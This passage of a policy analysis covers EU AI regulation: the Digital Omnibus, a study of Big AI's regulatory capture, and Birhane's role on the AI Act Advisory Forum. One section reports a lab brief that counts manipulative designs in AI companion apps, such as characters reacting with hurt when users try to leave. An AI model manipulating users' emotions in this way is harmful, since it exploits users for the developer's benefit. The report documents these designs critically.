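Birhane has made no known statement on the bill or the Office's independence. The press reports of the February hearing attribute the concern about independence to Gibney and Jakubowska. The four recent policy contributions that the AI Accountability Lab highlights, dated November 2025 to April 2026, are all about EU matters. She or her colleagues may have responded to the enterprise committee's public consultation on the bill, but the committee had not published the results by late June. A regulator under a minister's influence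 would be hard to reconcile with her call for active enforcement, but that is not enough to count her among the bill's critics.

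## What has she argued about EU law and industry influence?

The AIAL's recent policy work has mostly been about the EU, and its main target has been the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The lab made two contributions to the dispute over the package, neither of which carries Birhane's name. She makes her own argument about EU lawmaking as first author of a 2026 study on how AI companies influence the rules meant for them.

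### The Digital Omnibus and the case for it

The Commission asked for views from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and published two proposals on 19 November. One, which critics call the Data Omnibus, covers data protection and cybersecurity. The other, the AI Omnibus, amends the EU AI Act.

The biggest change in the AI Omnibus was to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission wanted to delay them until technical standards were ready, while the European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. They agreed a text on 7 May 2026, and it has been in force since July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

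In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) sets out the Commission's reasons for the changes. Standards and guidance were late, and some member states had been slow to name their authorities, so companies would have had to comply before getting detailed instructions on how to do so. The Commission also estimated that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Both reasons reflected a wider concern, taken from Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy, that heavy regulation makes European companies less competitive.

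The late standards are a good argument for a delay, but a much weaker one for the rest of the proposal. More than half of the estimated saving, €222.75 million, came from ending the requirement that companies make sure their staff understood the AI they used. That duty did not depend on the missing standards. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It therefore estimated companies' savings without assessing what other people might lose.

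### What the AIAL asked for

Birhane's colleague Harshvardhan Pandit wrote the lab's response to the consultation, *Comments to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification) Consultation* (Pandit, 2025). He was responding to the Commission's plans, since he submitted the comments five weeks before the proposals came out. He accepted that Europe needs to be competitive, but objected mainly that the Commission wanted to remove "red tape" without assessing the effect on people's rights.

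Much of the response concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission planned to drop some of its record-keeping requirements. Pandit argued that this would make it harder for organisations to respect people's rights and harder to hold those organisations to account. He urged the Commission not to reopen the GDPR at all, and to focus on enforcing it and helping organisations comply. He also wanted the Commission to address cookie banners by tackling the tracking behind them.

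According to Niestadt, small companies that answered the consultation similarly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than legal changes. But help with compliance probably could not have produced the missing standards by August 2026, so Pandit's alternative is more convincing on data protection than on the AI Act's timetable.

In spring 2026, as the EU institutions prepared to negotiate the final text of the AI Omnibus, the AIAL and 39 other organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which called for the Omnibus to be rejected outright. They were particularly concerned about the Commission's proposal to end a registration requirement for a public database. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a high-risk area, but it must register that decision in the database. This entry could be the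 only public trace of the system.

The table compares the critics' main demands with the agreed text. It draws on two analyses by opponents of the law, *The AI Omnibus* (2026) by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and *AI Omnibus* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL).

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Reject the AI Omnibus | Refused |
| Keep the original dates for high-risk duties | Refused: delays of 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for AI in products |
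| Keep full registration of systems that providers exempt | Partly met: providers must register, but need not publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system |
| Let human rights bodies demand documents directly | Mostly refused: they must go through market surveillance authorities, unless another law gives them access |
| Leave the rules for AI in products alone | Partly met: machinery moves to its own safety law, but medical devices stay under the AI Act |
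| Keep assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Met, though organisations can reuse parts of their data protection assessments |

In practice, the delay could extend past the new dates. EDRi points out that systems on the market before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless their makers substantially modify them. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. This matters for the AIAL's concern about public services because a welfare office could buy a scoring tool in 2027 and use it for years before the rules applied.

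The final text also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Ireland's AI Advisory Council had asked for such a ban in January, and got it through a law that the AIAL wanted to stop. The two positions do not directly conflict, as the letter's signatories did not discuss the ban. No evidence has come to light that the Council's advice influenced the ban.

Pandit's demand on the GDPR was still unresolved in May 2026, while negotiations on the Data Omnibus continued. ECNL considered that proposal the greater threat, partly because it would narrow the definition of personal data.

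### A study of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry comes to steer the rules or the bodies meant to control it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out to list the ways this can happen in AI. They use "Big AI" to mean the handful of companies that build and deploy large AI models, such as Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

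Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, to draft a list of mechanisms. They tested the list on 25 news articles, applied a revised version to 75 more, and then settled on a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
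|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies they regulated, or owning shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Using small firms to oppose a policy, setting standards through a monopoly |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
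| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down risks |

The researchers picked the first 25 articles at random from 100 they had collected themselves. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around four events: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier study had rated Reuters the most reliable source, and filtered these by words in the title and then by relevance. They drew the 75 from the 181 articles that remained.

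Two researchers read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the evidence. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one reader had classed a partnership between the French company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, but the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

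The researchers found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 articles had none. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law, which included disputed readings of privacy, copyright, competition and labour law. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness.

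### What a sample of news can show

Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The figure of 249 counts labels in 100 articles. Another team could well have reached a different total, given how often the readers disagreed at first.

The choice of articles also greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters set. The researchers had collected articles about regulation and capture for the first set, so it was bound to mention lobbying more often. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* obscures this difference by describing all 100 articles as coverage of the events.

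News reports are better evidence of what companies say in public than of what they achieve in private. If a private meeting changes a law, there may be no article to count. But a report about a company breaking privacy law could count as elusion of law even if a regulator had just fined the company, which would suggest that the regulator was doing its job.

The labels also do not show whether an industry argument is correct. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's talk of burdens and competitiveness matches the narratives in their study, but the standards really were late. Officials may repeat an industry's argument because they gave in to pressure or because they checked it and found it sound, and a short news story will rarely show which.

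The taxonomy is therefore most useful as a list of things for journalists and researchers to investigate. The paper also urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Its count of news articles can't support that recommendation, though the wider research it reviews may.

Many of their remedies come from work on other industries. They recommend separating public and private interests, with binding rules for contact between government and companies, and declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making. They also want to protect research from industry influence and to support independent audits, investigative journalism and legal action. A government already captured by industry may not adopt such safeguards, so they look to public campaigns and labour movements to apply pressure. They admit that similar efforts against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often fallen short.

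### Would the study's categories cover the Irish Council?

Ireland's Council included employees of OpenAI and Amazon, both of which Birhane and colleagues count as Big AI. Of their 27 mechanisms, "direct involvement in rule-making" comes closest to describing such a body, though not exactly. It applies when companies or others help develop law or policy without a clear legal mandate or authorisation.

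The Council was not set up by statute, which is a reason to include it in the category. But a minister appointed the members and published their task, which looks like authorisation. The members also advised as private individuals and made no rules themselves. The Council therefore seems to fall narrowly outside the category.

Elsewhere, the paper objects that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, "drafted with industry participation", became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. This suggests distrust of arrangements in which companies help write the rules. Yet the paper also cites advice from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to involve a range of interests, which a mixed council could do. The declarations of interest it calls for would have filled a gap in the Council's published terms.

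Birhane is not known to have commented on company employees serving on the Council or similar expert bodies. It is unclear whether she considers their membership a form of capture, and her decision to serve alongside them does not settle this.

### A demand for new rules on AI companions

The AI Accountability Lab has also asked the EU to extend the AI Act. Its July 2026 policy brief, *AI Companions*, is about chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. Pandit did the policy analysis and wrote the text, while Birhane and five colleagues evaluated the apps.

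They examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They counted 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs likely to manipulate users for the developer's benefit, and 171 features that made the software seem human. Replika, for example, has a diary of what its character supposedly did while the user was away. Characters often reacted with hurt or confusion when a user wanted to leave.

The AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The lab argued that a notice at sign-up and a fixed line on the screen do little over months of use, and suggested repeated warnings based on time or the number of messages. Above all, it called on the EU to recognise AI companions as a distinct high-risk category, which would require providers to assess risks, allow human oversight, report incidents and monitor their products after release. The lab also wanted the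 planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, to cover manipulative AI design.

The counts describe how the companies built these apps and don't measure harm to users. The authors acknowledge that they could not confirm how well the designs manipulate people. For evidence of harm, they rely on other research and on press reports, including cases of self-harm and suicide among minors. Their own findings support enforcing existing law more strongly than they support claims of harm. For example, they could find an EU representative, which the GDPR requires, for only one of the five apps.

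The lab had opposed the AI Omnibus but was now asking for a change to the same law. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because it had objected to weaker protection and the lack of an impact assessment, and a new high-risk category would strengthen protection. By the lab's own standard, though, the Commission should first assess the effects of that change.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

In June 2026 the ADAPT Centre announced Birhane's election to the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The Commission appoints the forum's members, though the announcement called it an election. It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants, three of them from Ireland. Birhane said she was pleased to support the "effective and timely implementation" of EU law.

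Unlike the Irish Council, the Forum has a legal basis, Article 67 of the AI Act. Members serve for two years, renewable once, and must meet at least twice a year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), they may prepare opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and must publish an annual report. The Commission must also consult the Forum when requesting technical standards. This may be the members' best opportunity to influence the Act, because the standards will determine much of what the duties for high-risk systems require in practice. But the Forum can only advise, and one member among 174 has limited influence.

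The Forum also started too late to advise on the AI Omnibus. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, after the institutions had agreed on the text. The AIAL had protested in April by signing Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. Its signatories argued that, without the Forum, influence depended on connections in Brussels that many civil society groups lack.

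The Act requires the Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, but in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted only 36 members from non-profits and asked whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". That figure does not show that companies have a majority, as academics such as Birhane are presumably on the non-commercial side too. The capture study's category of direct involvement in rule-making would not cover companies on the Forum, however much influence they have, because they have a clear legal mandate to take part.

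At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. Members also joined a discussion of either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The first topic closely matches the AIAL's July brief. However, the Commission has not published who took part in which discussion, and Birhane's contribution to the Forum so far is unknown.
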